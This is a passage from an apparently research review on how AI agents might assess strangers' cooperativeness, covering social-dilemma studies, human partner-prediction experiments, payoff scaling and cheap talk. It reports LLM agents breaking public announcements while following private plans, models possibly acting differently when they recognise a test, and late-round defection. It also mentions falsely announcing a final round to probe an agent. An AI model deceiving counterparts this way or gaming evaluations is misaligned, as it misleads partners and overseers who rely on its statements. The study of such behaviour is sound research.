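A counterpart on a platform is a model together with its owner's instructions, its memory and the tools it can use. Suppose both property firms and a third firm use the same model. One of the two property firms tells its agent to build good relations with other firms, and the other tells its agent never to give anything away first. The third firm's agent might be willing to send its half of the register but have no permission to release files. Only the first firm's agent will send its half.

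Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, measured how much instructions matter compared with the choice of model. They asked three models to write strategies for several social dilemmas, with either a selfish or a collective attitude, and to turn each strategy into code. For every combination of model, attitude and game they collected 512 strategies, then ran each one against every possible sequence of moves by three opponents over seven rounds. These are the average cooperation rates in the public goods game, where players decide whether to pay into a pot that benefits everyone:

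| | Collective instructions | Selfish instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 68% | 8% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite** | 39% | 14% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 67% | 9% |

If half of all owners gave collective instructions and half gave selfish ones, an assessor who knew only the model's name would expect a cooperation rate of 38% from Claude or GPT and about 27% from Gemini. An assessor who knew only the instructions would expect about 58% if they were collective and 10% if they were selfish. In all three games that Willis and colleagues used, the least cooperative model with collective instructions cooperated more than the most cooperative model with selfish ones.

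Real instructions are usually less blunt than "selfish" or "altruistic", so the model may have more influence when its owner just asks for a good deal. Strong instructions can also make different models behave alike. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three models given selfish personalities soon settled on nearly identical choices, while their choices varied more under cooperative personalities.

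Agents with the same model and similar prompts may be hard to tell apart. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that simulated agents varied less in how often they cooperated than people did. If agents on one model vary little, most of the differences an assessor could find among them would come from their owners.

Owners can also change their minds about how cooperative their agents should be. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of others earning more. When agents played in groups of 64, the share of users with collective instructions ended at 19% or less in every game. Cooperators became scarce even though the models themselves never changed, and that scarcity would make any favourable judgement of an agent less trustworthy.

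### Why studies disagree about the starting point

Some studies report that recent models almost always defect, and others that certain models nearly always cooperate. They differ in how they set up the game and in what they told the models to want:

| | Encounter | Goal in the prompt | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tewolde and colleagues** | One round | Maximise own points | Almost none, except from GPT-4o |
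| **Payne and Alloui-Cros** | 75% chance of ending each round | Maximise total score | Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.2%, GPT-4o mini 95.7% |
| **Pal and colleagues** | "Several rounds" | None, though points add up | Four of five models always cooperated in round one |
| **Affonso** | Ten rounds, announced | None in the sample prompt | 1.5% to 71.5% |

Changing one feature of the setup can sharply change how much a model cooperates. In CoopEval, cooperation rose sharply when Tewolde and colleagues repeated the game. Pal and colleagues kept the game fixed but added the instruction "Maximize your own number of points", and Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then defected almost always. The same model could therefore easily appear as a cooperator in one study and a defector in another.

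How cooperative a model is also depends on how much context it gets. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models 490 prisoner's dilemmas with nothing but the payoffs, and the vast majority of models defected. The models cooperated more in realistic scenarios, but adding explicit payoffs to those scenarios made them more self-interested again.

These differences don't explain everything. Older models also seem to have responded less to the incentives they faced. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating even when its goal was to maximise its score and another round was unlikely, and GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of CoopEval's single-round games.

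The low figures are the safer starting point for a one-off deal between agents with different owners. Such agents will normally have instructions to serve their owners, which is closer to "maximise your points" than to having no goal. A realistic setting may raise cooperation somewhat, but nobody has yet measured the effect by testing the same recent models in single encounters, with and without a goal, in both bare and realistic settings.

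### Whether these games measure the right thing

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* is sceptical of the whole approach. It argues that prisoner's dilemmas are too simple to predict behaviour in real settings, that training data probably includes them, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It adds that apparent cooperation may be strategic incompetence, and so could be falsely reassuring. It favours using many different tasks to measure separate properties, such as whether an agent keeps commitments even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

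The worry about incompetence applies to the small models that overlooked the last round, but less to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which saw the opportunity and took it. The worry about simplicity is harder to answer. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance* argues that behaviour in such games carries over to teams of models doing scientific work, but the experiments on information sharing showed that successful teamwork also takes competence.

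Even if researchers measured separate properties, they would still have to check whether the same agents do well in different settings, because an agent that keeps its commitments in one task might break them in another.

### The stability an assessor needs

An assessor choosing between two strangers needs only their ranking to stay the same across settings, not their rates of cooperation. Suppose agent A cooperates 90% of the time in a test and 50% of the time on a platform, while agent B cooperates 60% and 20% of the time. Both cooperate much less on the platform, but an assessor who relied on the test would still correctly choose A.

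Models sometimes keep the same cooperativeness ranking even when their behaviour changes a lot. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash in both the 2025 tournaments and Affonso's later games, although its cooperation rate was about 88% in the first tournament that included it and 50% in Affonso's games. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, presenting the game as a community project cut the share of free riders among agents running OpenAI's o1-mini from 69.3% to 45.7%. There were no free riders among agents running Llama 3.3 70B under either description, so the two models ranked in the same order both times.

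To decide whether to deal with anyone, the assessor needs to know how far cooperation usually falls between the test and the platform, as well as the ranking. If A's cooperation rate on the platform were 30%, A would still be the better of the two, but helping it would lose 0.1 on average, because the land-register exchange is worthwhile only when the rate is above one in three.

Rankings of models by cooperativeness are least dependable when the models have reason to defect, which is when an assessor most needs them. With selfish instructions, the order of the three models tested by Willis and colleagues changed from game to game. Gemini cooperated most in the public goods game and least when the players shared a resource that could run out. For nine rounds, Gemini 3 Pro looked like a far better partner than GPT-5 Nano, but in the tenth it was no better. A test meant to predict behaviour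 in a single encounter therefore has to include a point at which the agent believes it will lose nothing by defecting.

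## What a short interaction or test reveals

Long before there were AI agents to test, researchers asked whether strangers can judge each other's cooperativeness. Robert Frank argued that feelings such as guilt reveal who is cooperative. If so, a brief meeting should be enough to tell cooperators from defectors. Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested this in 1993.

### How well strangers predict each other

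In one experiment, 99 participants talked in groups of three for 30 minutes. They knew that each of them would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the others, and they could make non-binding promises. Each person then predicted what the other two would do, and the predictions were right more often than expected by chance.

This test is fairly demanding because anyone who planned to defect had half an hour to appear trustworthy. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combined the test's results with those of two later experiments of the same kind and three new ones. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), by contrast, the participants chatted without knowing that a game would follow.

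| Experiment | Contact | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993)** | 30 minutes, groups of three | 198 | Better than chance |
| **Brosig (2002)** | 10 minutes, pairs | 394 | Odds ratio 2.6 |
| **Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012)** | 10 minutes, pairs | 158 | Better than chance |
| **Sparks and colleagues, study 1** | 25 minutes, groups of three or four | 168 | Odds ratio 0.9 |
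| **Sparks and colleagues, study 2** | 30 minutes, groups of three | 167 | Odds ratio 2.2 |
| **Sparks and colleagues, study 3** | 10 to 20 minutes, pairs or groups of three | 283 | Odds ratio 4.0 |
| **Manson and colleagues** | 10 minutes, groups of three, game not announced | 206 | 109 correct, 108 expected by chance |

The percentage of correct predictions can be misleading because it depends on how many people cooperate. Participants in the small-talk experiment were right 53% of the time. But 66% of decisions were cooperative, so someone could have been right 66% of the time by always predicting cooperation.

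An odds ratio avoids this problem. It divides the odds that a judge predicts cooperation from a cooperator by the odds that the judge predicts it from a defector. In terms of the hit rate a and the false-acceptance rate e, it is

[a / (1 − a)] / [e / (1 − e)].

Across the six experiments with an announced game, Sparks and colleagues found an odds ratio of 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57), where 1 would mean no skill at judging partners. People can therefore do better than guessing even when their partners have a reason to mislead them. The estimate is slightly conservative because it leaves out players who openly said they would defect, and their partners always believed them.

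An odds ratio of 2.19 corresponds to about 60% accuracy if a judge recognises cooperators and defectors equally well. In the land-register game, cooperators with that accuracy never do better than defectors, however common cooperators are. The confidence interval runs from about 54% to 65% accuracy, and even at 65%, cooperators would have to make up 58% of the population to do better. In five of the seven experiments, helping gave the partner only twice what the helper gave up, so the players would have needed even better judgement than the property agents do.

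People also tended to predict cooperation too often. With the same odds ratio, a judge who accepts 80% of cooperators accepts about 65% of defectors. Such a judge is only 1.24 times as likely to accept a cooperator as a defector, and the land-register game requires a ratio above 1.5.

A stricter judge might do better. If the odds ratio stayed the same, a judge who accepted only 30% of cooperators would accept about 16% of defectors, which is good enough if at least 60% of the population cooperates. However, the judge would also turn away 70% of cooperators. Sparks and colleagues found some evidence that people were more confident when they were right, so acting only on confident predictions may be one way to be strict.

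### Why the experiments disagree

Longer contact doesn't seem to explain the better results. Brosig's participants predicted well after 10 minutes, while those in the first study by Sparks and colleagues did no better than chance after 25. That study had the largest groups, and Frank and his co-authors had suggested that people learn more about each other in small groups. But this is only one study, and its confidence interval, from 0.47 to 1.73, doesn't rule out some skill.

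In two small samples, already knowing the other person didn't reliably improve predictions. The acquainted pairs in Brosig's experiment predicted each other perfectly, but acquaintances in the first study by Sparks and colleagues were right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance.

Announcing the game in advance probably matters more. When people know what is coming, they can ask each other how they will play and listen for a lie. Manson and colleagues regard this as a different task from detecting defectors, because the judge is assessing a particular statement as well as a person. Two AI agents about to exchange halves of a land register also know what is coming, so the more favourable results are the relevant ones.

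The small-talk participants may also have guessed less accurately because they chose their own moves before guessing their partners' moves, whereas Reed and colleagues asked for predictions first. The small-talk participants' guesses matched their own choices 87% of the time, perhaps because they were justifying what they had just done or assuming that others were like them.

Outsiders who watched videos of the conversations had no move of their own to justify. Those who watched without knowing about the game guessed correctly 228 times out of 409, compared with 210 expected by chance. The difference could be luck, and viewers who knew about the game in advance did no better than chance.

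The participants in the small-talk experiment also missed available evidence. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about mild psychopathic traits were less likely to cooperate with partners who had often interrupted them. Yet once Manson and colleagues controlled for the partners' own choices, partners expected people with higher scores to be more cooperative. The researchers explain this by noting that such people can be charming. If so, longer small talk might have made the predictions less accurate.

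Manson and colleagues describe an experiment by DeSteno and colleagues in which strangers who had talked face to face predicted each other's choices more accurately than strangers who had only chatted online. This is the most discouraging human result for AI agents, because agents that exchange text resemble the online group. DeSteno and colleagues linked four gestures, including crossed arms and leaning back, to less generous behaviour. Manson and colleagues counted the same gestures and found no connection with defection, so it remains unclear which cues helped the people who met in person.

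An assessor with access to an AI agent can test it in ways that wouldn't work on a person. The assessor can put the same question to a hundred fresh copies of the agent, then change one detail and ask again, and no copy will remember the earlier tests.

### Forecasting a model from a few scenarios

Za, Panos and Čuhel used this kind of access in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a poster at an ICML machine-learning conference event in July 2026. They collected more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game-theoretic scenarios and developed a method that forecasts a model's unseen behaviour from how it behaves in only 5 to 10 calibration scenarios. The forecasts had an average R² of 0.51, and the best reached 0.70.

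R² compares a forecast with predicting the average every time. A score of 0 means the forecast does no better than the average, and 1 means it is always exactly right. At 0.51, the forecast accounts for about half of the variation in behaviour. Suppose cooperation rates typically lie 20 percentage points away from their average. A forecast with an R² of 0.51 would then typically miss by about 14 points, and one with an R² of 0.70 by about 11.

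That is a useful improvement for so few observations, but it doesn't give a hit rate or a false-acceptance rate. A predictor can get a respectable R² by learning that models cooperate more in some games than in others. It may still be poor at predicting which of two agents will defect in a particular game, which is what an agent choosing a partner needs to know.

The researchers made these forecasts, rather than having the models judge each other, and the models had nothing to gain from misleading anyone. An agent on a platform could easily ask an unfamiliar counterpart ten questions, but the counterpart might recognise the test and behave differently, as the Cooperative AI Foundation warns.

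Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" moved different model families in opposite directions. A calibration of the bare model may therefore fail once an owner adds instructions. The assessor would have to calibrate the agent as its owner has set it up, and do so again whenever the owner changed the prompt.

### Five rounds that look the same

An assessor that can't put scenarios to an agent can still play a few rounds with it. Suppose the two property agents exchange five small batches of records before the main deal. Sending a batch lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. If both agents send every batch, the assessor has seen five cooperative moves but learned little about the rule that produced them.

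A partner that has cooperated in every round so far might always cooperate, play tit for tat, or be a grim punisher, which cooperates until the other side defects once and then never cooperates again. These rules differ only in how they respond to a defection, so they produce the same moves as long as nobody defects. More rounds of mutual cooperation would not show which rule the partner is following.

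The assessor can find out by withholding its third batch and then going back to cooperation. Writing C for cooperation and D for defection, the results are these:

| Partner's rule | Moves if the assessor always cooperates | Moves if the assessor defects in round three | Assessor's total after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | C C C C C | C C C C C | 11 |
| **Tit for tat** | C C C C C | C C C D C | 8 |
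| **Grim punisher** | C C C C C | C C C D D | 5 |

Without the provocation, the assessor would have earned 10 from any of them. It earns 1 more by testing the unconditional cooperator and 2 less by testing tit for tat. If it tests the grim punisher, it earns 5 less by the end of round five and loses all later cooperation. The test also harms a partner that would have cooperated throughout, because that partner sends its third batch and gets nothing, so it is 3 worse off in that round.

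One provocation may not be enough either. Another well-known rule, win-stay lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. If the assessor defects only in round three, this rule plays C C C D D, just as the grim punisher does. To tell the two apart, the assessor would have to defect again in round five. Win-stay lose-shift would then return to cooperation in round six, while the grim punisher would keep defecting. By then, the partner would have good reason to think the assessor is a defector.

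A provocation shows how an agent reacts to bad treatment. It does not expose a fourth kind of agent, which sends all five batches because it wants the main deal, then keeps its half of the register. To detect that agent, a probe must include a temptation, meaning a chance to profit from defecting without consequences.

An assessor will find it hard to run a trial in which defecting has no consequences without deceiving the agent. If the agent knows that a larger deal may follow, defecting in the trial could lose it that deal. The assessor could falsely announce that the trial is their last exchange, but the trick would stop working once agents learned to expect it.

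### Programs that put a name to a strategy

Researchers have tried to automate the identification of players' strategies from short games. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* trained several kinds of classifier on artificial games between programs that followed known rules, some of them with a 5% chance of a random slip. It then used the best classifier to label games played by language models, and took the labels as signs of the models' "behavioural intentions".

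*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, by many of the same researchers, is more cautious. It compares ten rounds of play with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and win-stay lose-shift. A lookup first finds every rule that fits all ten rounds exactly. If only one rule fits, the agent gets that label. If several fit, a small neural network chooses among them, and if none fits, the network chooses among all four. The researchers record which case applied, so readers can tell an exact match from the network's best guess.

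The network identified a player's rule correctly 98.5% of the time on new artificial games like those it had trained on, and 93.6% of the time when the players also made random mistakes. These figures are high partly because every artificial player followed one of the four rules. The training data contained no games by language models. A language model may follow a different rule, or no fixed rule, and the network will still assign it one of the four.

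The researchers warn that a label shows only which rule a model's moves most resemble, not which strategy the model is using. An agent that cooperates with a cooperative partner for nine rounds and defects in the tenth differs from an unconditional cooperator by only one move. It could therefore be labelled an unconditional cooperator, even though the defection is the move that matters in a single encounter.

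The same study found that a model's next move generally depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's. So if an agent keeps cooperating after an assessor defects to provoke it, it may just be repeating its own previous move, which the assessor could mistake for forgiveness.

### Small stakes and large ones

An agent could gain a lot from a small trial exchange if the trial predicted how a stranger would act in a larger one. Suppose that half of all strangers cooperate. An agent that helps everyone in the land-register game earns 0.5 on average. If it first offers each stranger an exchange one-tenth the size, it risks only 0.1. If the trial perfectly predicts the stranger's choice in the full exchange, the agent can then help only the cooperators and earn about 1 on average, twice as much.

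How useful a small-stakes test is depends on whether the agent would behave the same way at large stakes. Standard game theory gives some reason to expect that it would. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of the outcomes or the best reply to any move, so an agent that cares only about its payoffs should play both versions the same way.

The payoff-scaling study tested this prediction on five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20. Each model played ten-round games against copies of itself, and the prompts stated the number of rounds in advance. The game was a criminal interrogation in which players tried to keep their penalties low. In the basic version, each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other player got 10.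 The study multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and ran 10,000 games in five languages.

Cooperation changed substantially with the size of the stakes, often in opposite directions for different models, so an average over all five would have hidden much of the change. No single correction, such as assuming that agents cooperate a little less when more is at stake, would work for every model.

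The researchers told some agents that they were cooperative and others that they were selfish. In the result most troubling for an assessor, all five models cooperated more with the selfish instruction than with the cooperative one when no number in the payoff table was above 1. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more with the cooperative instruction.

If someone used a very small trial to choose between two Claude agents, one with each instruction, the trial would favour the selfish agent, even though the other would be more cooperative in the larger deal.

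In this experiment, though, the stakes were only numbers in a prompt. The results show that models respond to the size of the numerals, which is slightly different from responding to real value. A model that reacts to numerals might treat an exchange worth 3 dollars differently from the same exchange described as worth 300 cents. An assessor could guard against this by choosing units so that the numbers in the trial match those in the main deal. That would not help with an agent that behaves well when little is at stake and defects when the real gain is large.

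Some of the variation between languages may come from differences between the prompts. The Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but told the models to maximise a reward, so the researchers treat the five languages as five different prompts. In several cases they used smaller or cheaper versions of the models, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

### Whether agents act on what they learn

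Even a good assessment is useful only if it changes what an agent does. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured this by having five small open-weight models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against fixed programs. Generous programs helped sustain mutual cooperation, while extortionate ones took advantage of a partner's cooperation. Each model's score was its cooperation rate with generous programs minus its rate with extortionate ones. A model that treats both alike scores 0, whether it always cooperates or always defects.

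The three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had an average gap of 0.29, meaning they cooperated 29 percentage points more often with generous partners. The gap was 0.53 for Qwen3-8B, 0.33 for a small DeepSeek model and 0.02 for Olmo. The two instruction-tuned models, which answer without such steps, had an average gap of −0.03. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, cooperated more after a partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

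Qwen's written reasoning helps to explain why learning about a partner did not always lead to cooperation. In one game, it estimated from past moves that its partner cooperated about half the time, then used that estimate to work out what each move would earn in that round alone. Defecting earns more in a single round whatever the estimate is, but this game was repeated, so Qwen's current move could still affect its partner's later ones.

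Jung and colleagues then added a sentence reminding the models that the best move for one round may not give the highest total score. Qwen's gap rose from 0.53 to 0.80, but the reminder did not help Llama. Qwen evidently could tell the two kinds of partner apart but needed the reminder to act on the difference. The paper's summary table compares Qwen's 0.80 with the three-model average of 0.29, which makes the improvement look larger than it was.

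The reminder would be no use in a genuine single encounter, where there is no later score to protect.

These models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading ones. Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished much more sharply between cooperative and uncooperative moves in Affonso's games. Their small size may therefore explain some of the indifference in SODE. The agents in both experiments also learned about their partners only during the game.

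### Testing agents on one another

SODE's agents only chose moves, so we can infer their judgement of a partner only from those moves. The human experiments recorded judgements separately, and their design would need few changes to suit AI agents. Researchers could take agents from several developers and instruct some to be cooperative and others selfish, to create real differences to detect. They would pair the agents at random and let them exchange ten messages, play a small trial, or have no contact. Each agent would then privately state the probability that its partner will cooperate before choosing its own move in a single prisoner's dilemma.

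The no-contact group is essential because an agent might predict fairly well from general knowledge about language models. Researchers should also compare the predictions with two simple rules. The first, predicting cooperation every time, would have beaten the participants in the small-talk experiment. The second is to assume that the partner will do whatever the agent does. If agents predict no better after contact than these rules do, they have not learned anything useful about each other.

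The agents should not know which model they are facing, except in a condition that tests the effect of knowing. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played against the same language model, which was variously described to them as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. How much they cooperated depended on the description. An AI judge might likewise react to a counterpart's name and ignore how it acts.

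About 200 independent predictions would usually be enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from guessing. AI agents could make that many in an afternoon, but the predictions would not be independent if they all came from a few models. Researchers would learn a great deal about two models from a thousand conversations between their copies, but very little about an unfamiliar agent. The experiment would therefore need many models and instructions from many owners, including some instructions that the researchers did not write.

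In half of the games, agents should also be free to leave for a payoff of 0, which would show whether those that identify a defector avoid it.

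## What promises and conversation reveal

An agent can also ask its counterpart what it will do. One of the property agents might ask the other, "Will you send your half tonight?" and be told, "Yes, I promise." Economists call messages like these cheap talk because they cost nothing to send and bind nobody.

### Why everyone promises

Suppose a promise raises the chance that the listener sends its half of the register from 30% to 70%. That half is worth 3 to the agent making the promise, so promising raises the agent's expected payoff by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The gain is the same whether the agent intends to keep the promise or break it, so a selfish agent promises either way.

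If cooperators and defectors all promise to cooperate, a listener that believes promises has a hit rate of 1 and a false-acceptance rate of 1. The ratio of the two is 1, but the land-register game requires more than 1.5. If half of all strangers cooperate, half of those that promise will cooperate too, so a promise gives the listener no new information. A listener that works this out will ignore promises. Agents then gain nothing by promising, but they lose nothing either, so they may keep doing it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

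Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the general theory in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an informed party sends a message to another party, who then acts. The message can convey more when their interests are closer. In the donation game, every sender wants help, but the listener wants to help only cooperators, if anyone, so a defector has a reason to sound like a cooperator. Admitting a plan to defect is more believable, because a selfish agent gains nothing by falsely saying so.

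### How talk could help anyway

Talk works better when the parties mainly need to settle on a plan. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987), Joseph Farrell considered firms that might enter the same market and would lose money if they all did. Announcing their intentions sometimes helps them avoid this. Similarly, in the stag hunt, a hunter who means to catch a hare gets a payoff of 3 whatever the other hunter does, so it gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt the stag.

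Repetition gives the prisoner's dilemma some of this character. Suppose the property agents exchange batches of records, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and each considers two plans: always defect, or cooperate until the other defects. Two agents with the cooperative plan earn 10 each on average. When the plans differ, the defector earns 3 and the other agent loses 1, and two defectors earn nothing. If p is the probability that the other agent has the cooperative plan, cooperating is better when 10p − (1 − p) > 3p, which means p > 1/8, whereas in a single encounter defecting is better whatever p is. When the exchange is repeated, a message therefore only has to convince each agent that the other has more than a 1 in 8 chance of having the cooperative plan.

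Some senders also dislike lying. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg found that promises made people more trustworthy, which they explained by guilt about letting down someone whose expectations one has raised. An AI agent might have a similar reluctance from its training. Suppose breaking a promise takes k from an agent's payoff, and the listener helps only if it hears a promise. The agent gets 2 by promising and keeping its word, 3 − k by promising and breaking it, and 0 by staying silent. It therefore promises whatever k is, then keeps its word if k is above 1 and breaks it if k is below 1. The reluctance to lie makes some agents cooperate that otherwise wouldn't, but the listener can't use the promise to identify them because both kinds of agent make it.

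The listener would learn something from the promise if some agents were honest but unable to help. For example, an honest agent whose owner had locked its files would not promise to send them.

Finally, senders may reveal more than they intend. An agent that plans to defect might, for example, ask different questions from one that plans to cooperate, or insist too much on its own honesty. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, review experiments in which senders revealed more than the theory predicts, and others in which people believed messages more than it predicts, even though they knew the sender's incentives.

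### Changing behaviour and revealing it

Talk can change what agents do without helping a listener predict it, and it can help a listener predict what agents do without changing it. Suppose a conversation raises cooperation from 50% to 80%, and every agent promises to cooperate. The listener should now expect more cooperation overall, but it can't tell which agents will defect, because they all made the same promise. Conversely, an agent that says "I will defect" and then does so is more predictable but no more cooperative.

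Most experiments on talk compare cooperation with and without messages, so they measure only the change in behaviour. Sparks and colleagues combined experiments with people that measured prediction directly. Two of the recent AI studies, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), partly address prediction by checking agents' words against their later actions. An appendix to *Playing Against the Machine* does the same for people's chats. None of these studies asked a listener, after hearing a promise, how likely the speaker was to keep it.

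### People who talk with an AI

For *Playing Against the Machine*, 234 people each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either against GPT-5.2 or against other participants. They knew which kind of partner they had. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, and players with a chat window could write whatever they liked. The last two columns give the estimated share of people who followed each rule:

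| Partner | Chat | People's cooperation | Always cooperate | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | None | 49% | 6% | 9% |
| **AI** | Before the first round | 84% | 14% | 8% |
| **AI** | Before every round | 85% | 40% | 0% |
| **Person** | Before every round | 76% | 15% | 40% |

A single chat made people much more likely to cooperate but barely changed the AI's behavior. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of about 90% of games or more, with or without a chat, while people who couldn't chat did so only 58% of the time. When cooperation with the AI broke down, the person had defected first in at least 81% of cases. The chat therefore seems to have worked by getting people to cooperate with an AI that would have cooperated anyway. People weren't asked what they expected, so we can't tell whether chatting made them more confident in the AI or less willing to take advantage of it.

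People cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, a difference of borderline statistical significance that shrank to 3 points in the last three games. Some of the differences between groups might also reflect who took part, since the no-chat and human-partner groups played at one university and the other two groups at another.

The researchers conclude that people reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The evidence for the first part is fairly strong, because the estimated share of people playing tit for tat fell from 40% with a human partner to zero with the AI. The rise in unconditional cooperation from 15% to 40% could be chance (p = 0.062). Tit for tat and unconditional cooperation also look identical until someone defects, and only 16% of rounds in the games with repeated AI chat came after a defection. Even if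 the estimates are right, 54% of the people in those games followed other conditional rules, such as punishing a defection for two rounds. When people chatted with the AI only once, the share of unconditional cooperators was no higher than with a human partner. An AI agent that relied on people to tolerate its defections would therefore be taking a big risk.

### How much a promise predicted

When people talked to people, a given person made a promise in 45% of chat windows. Those who had promised cooperated in the next round 85% of the time, compared with 78% for those who hadn't. These figures imply that people who cooperated had promised to cooperate 47% of the time, while people who defected had promised to 37% of the time.

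A listener who believed everyone who promised and no one else would therefore have accepted cooperators 1.28 times as often as defectors, below the ratio of 1.5 that the land-register game requires. The corresponding odds ratio is about 1.5, compared with 2.19 for the people who judged strangers in person. The small difference between cooperators and defectors could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The games were also repeated, rather than single encounters.

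Other wording may have been more revealing. People who asked about their partner's plans cooperated 72% of the time, 11 percentage points less often than people who didn't ask. People who wrote about trust or reliability cooperated 62% of the time, though there were only 21 such messages. Such wording could be an unintended clue to what the sender will do. But people might also bring up trust because somebody has just defected, and then a listener would learn more from the last move than from the message.

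The paper also reports that players acted on promises of conditional cooperation in 94% to 98% of cases but carried out threats to punish only half the time. It presents this as a finding about the human participants, but the figures pool both sides of the conversation, and about 97% of these statements came from the AI. They mostly show that GPT-5.2 cooperated when it said it would and retaliated much less often than it threatened to. A person would have done well to believe its promises, but believing its threats would have made them more cautious than necessary.

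### Steadier play between small models

Lore and Heydari tested whether messages make weaker models more consistent. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and described the prisoner's dilemma in six ways, for example as a business matter or an environmental one. Pairs of agents running the same model played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end. In half the conditions, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every move. The prompt included a warning that messages weren't binding.

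For each condition, Lore and Heydari ran 100 games, averaged the cooperation rate in each round and fitted a smooth curve through the ten averages. They measured how far the averages typically lay from the curve. Messages reduced this distance in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and description, and 17 of the reductions were statistically significant. The largest reduction was for Qwen 2.5 7B in the business version, where the distance fell from 41 percentage points to less than half a point.

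Steady play need not be cooperative, since a group that always defects follows a perfectly smooth curve. Unsteady play can also be predictable. A population that switched between cooperation and defection every round would score as very unstable, but its next move would be easy to guess. Lore and Heydari also didn't check whether agents did what their messages said. A listener can conclude from this study that talking may stop a small model's behaviour from swinging wildly, but not that the model will keep its promises.

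Very short messages were less reliable even for this purpose. In a random network of 50 agents that could each send only one word, Qwen and Gemma were less steady than with no messages.

### Announcements that agents plan to break

Shi and colleagues separated what agents planned from what they announced. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and chose its action after receiving everyone else's announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of six games.

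One was the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 to the diner and adds 2 to the bill, while an expensive one is worth 10 and adds 8. Switching to the expensive dish gains a diner 5 in enjoyment and adds only 1.2 to its own share of the bill. Yet everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and only 2 if all order the expensive one. These are the results for groups of five copies of the same model:

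| | Announcements broken | Usual order | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 96.7% | Expensive | 2.00 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 98.4% | Cheap | 2.99 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 26.7% | Expensive | 2.00 |

GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, while Llama announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. A listener that believed the announcements would have trusted GPT-5.2, which defected, and distrusted Llama, which cooperated. It could have predicted both models well by learning each one's habits, but then it would be relying on past behaviour rather than the promise.

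GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round. Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second, because it stopped promising to cooperate and began announcing that it would defect. It still ordered the expensive dish, so its announcements became more informative without making anyone better off. The Claude agents' trust in one another, which they rated from 1 to 5 after each round, rose from 1.0 to as high as 2.9.

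Depending on the game, Claude broke between 0% and 62% of its announcements, GPT-5.2 between 15% and 97%, and Llama between 10% and 99%. Claude broke none in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. This game is a kind of five-player stag hunt, so a player gains nothing by falsely promising effort.

In most cases where an agent broke its announcement in the diner's dilemma, it had already written a private plan to do something else. GPT-5.2's order matched its plan 99.9% of the time but matched its announcement only 3.3% of the time, so a platform operator who could read the plans could have predicted the defection. Reading the plans would be less useful in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player must give up a small reward to spare the whole group a loss. There, GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements 71% of the time and its plans only 54%. Shi and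 colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision.

In groups that mixed models, misplaced trust left Llama worse off than the others. A single Llama agent dining with four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 per round, while the others averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, Llama averaged 0.02 and the others 2.62. It would have got 2 by ordering the expensive dish as they did. Llama did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

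Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. That may be part of it, but Llama also ordered the cheap dish in all-Llama groups, where the other members kept announcing the expensive one, so it may be inclined to cooperate whatever it hears. The explanation also doesn't account for why the Llamas came out well ahead in groups of two Llamas and three GPT-5.2 agents.

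### Public promises and private deals

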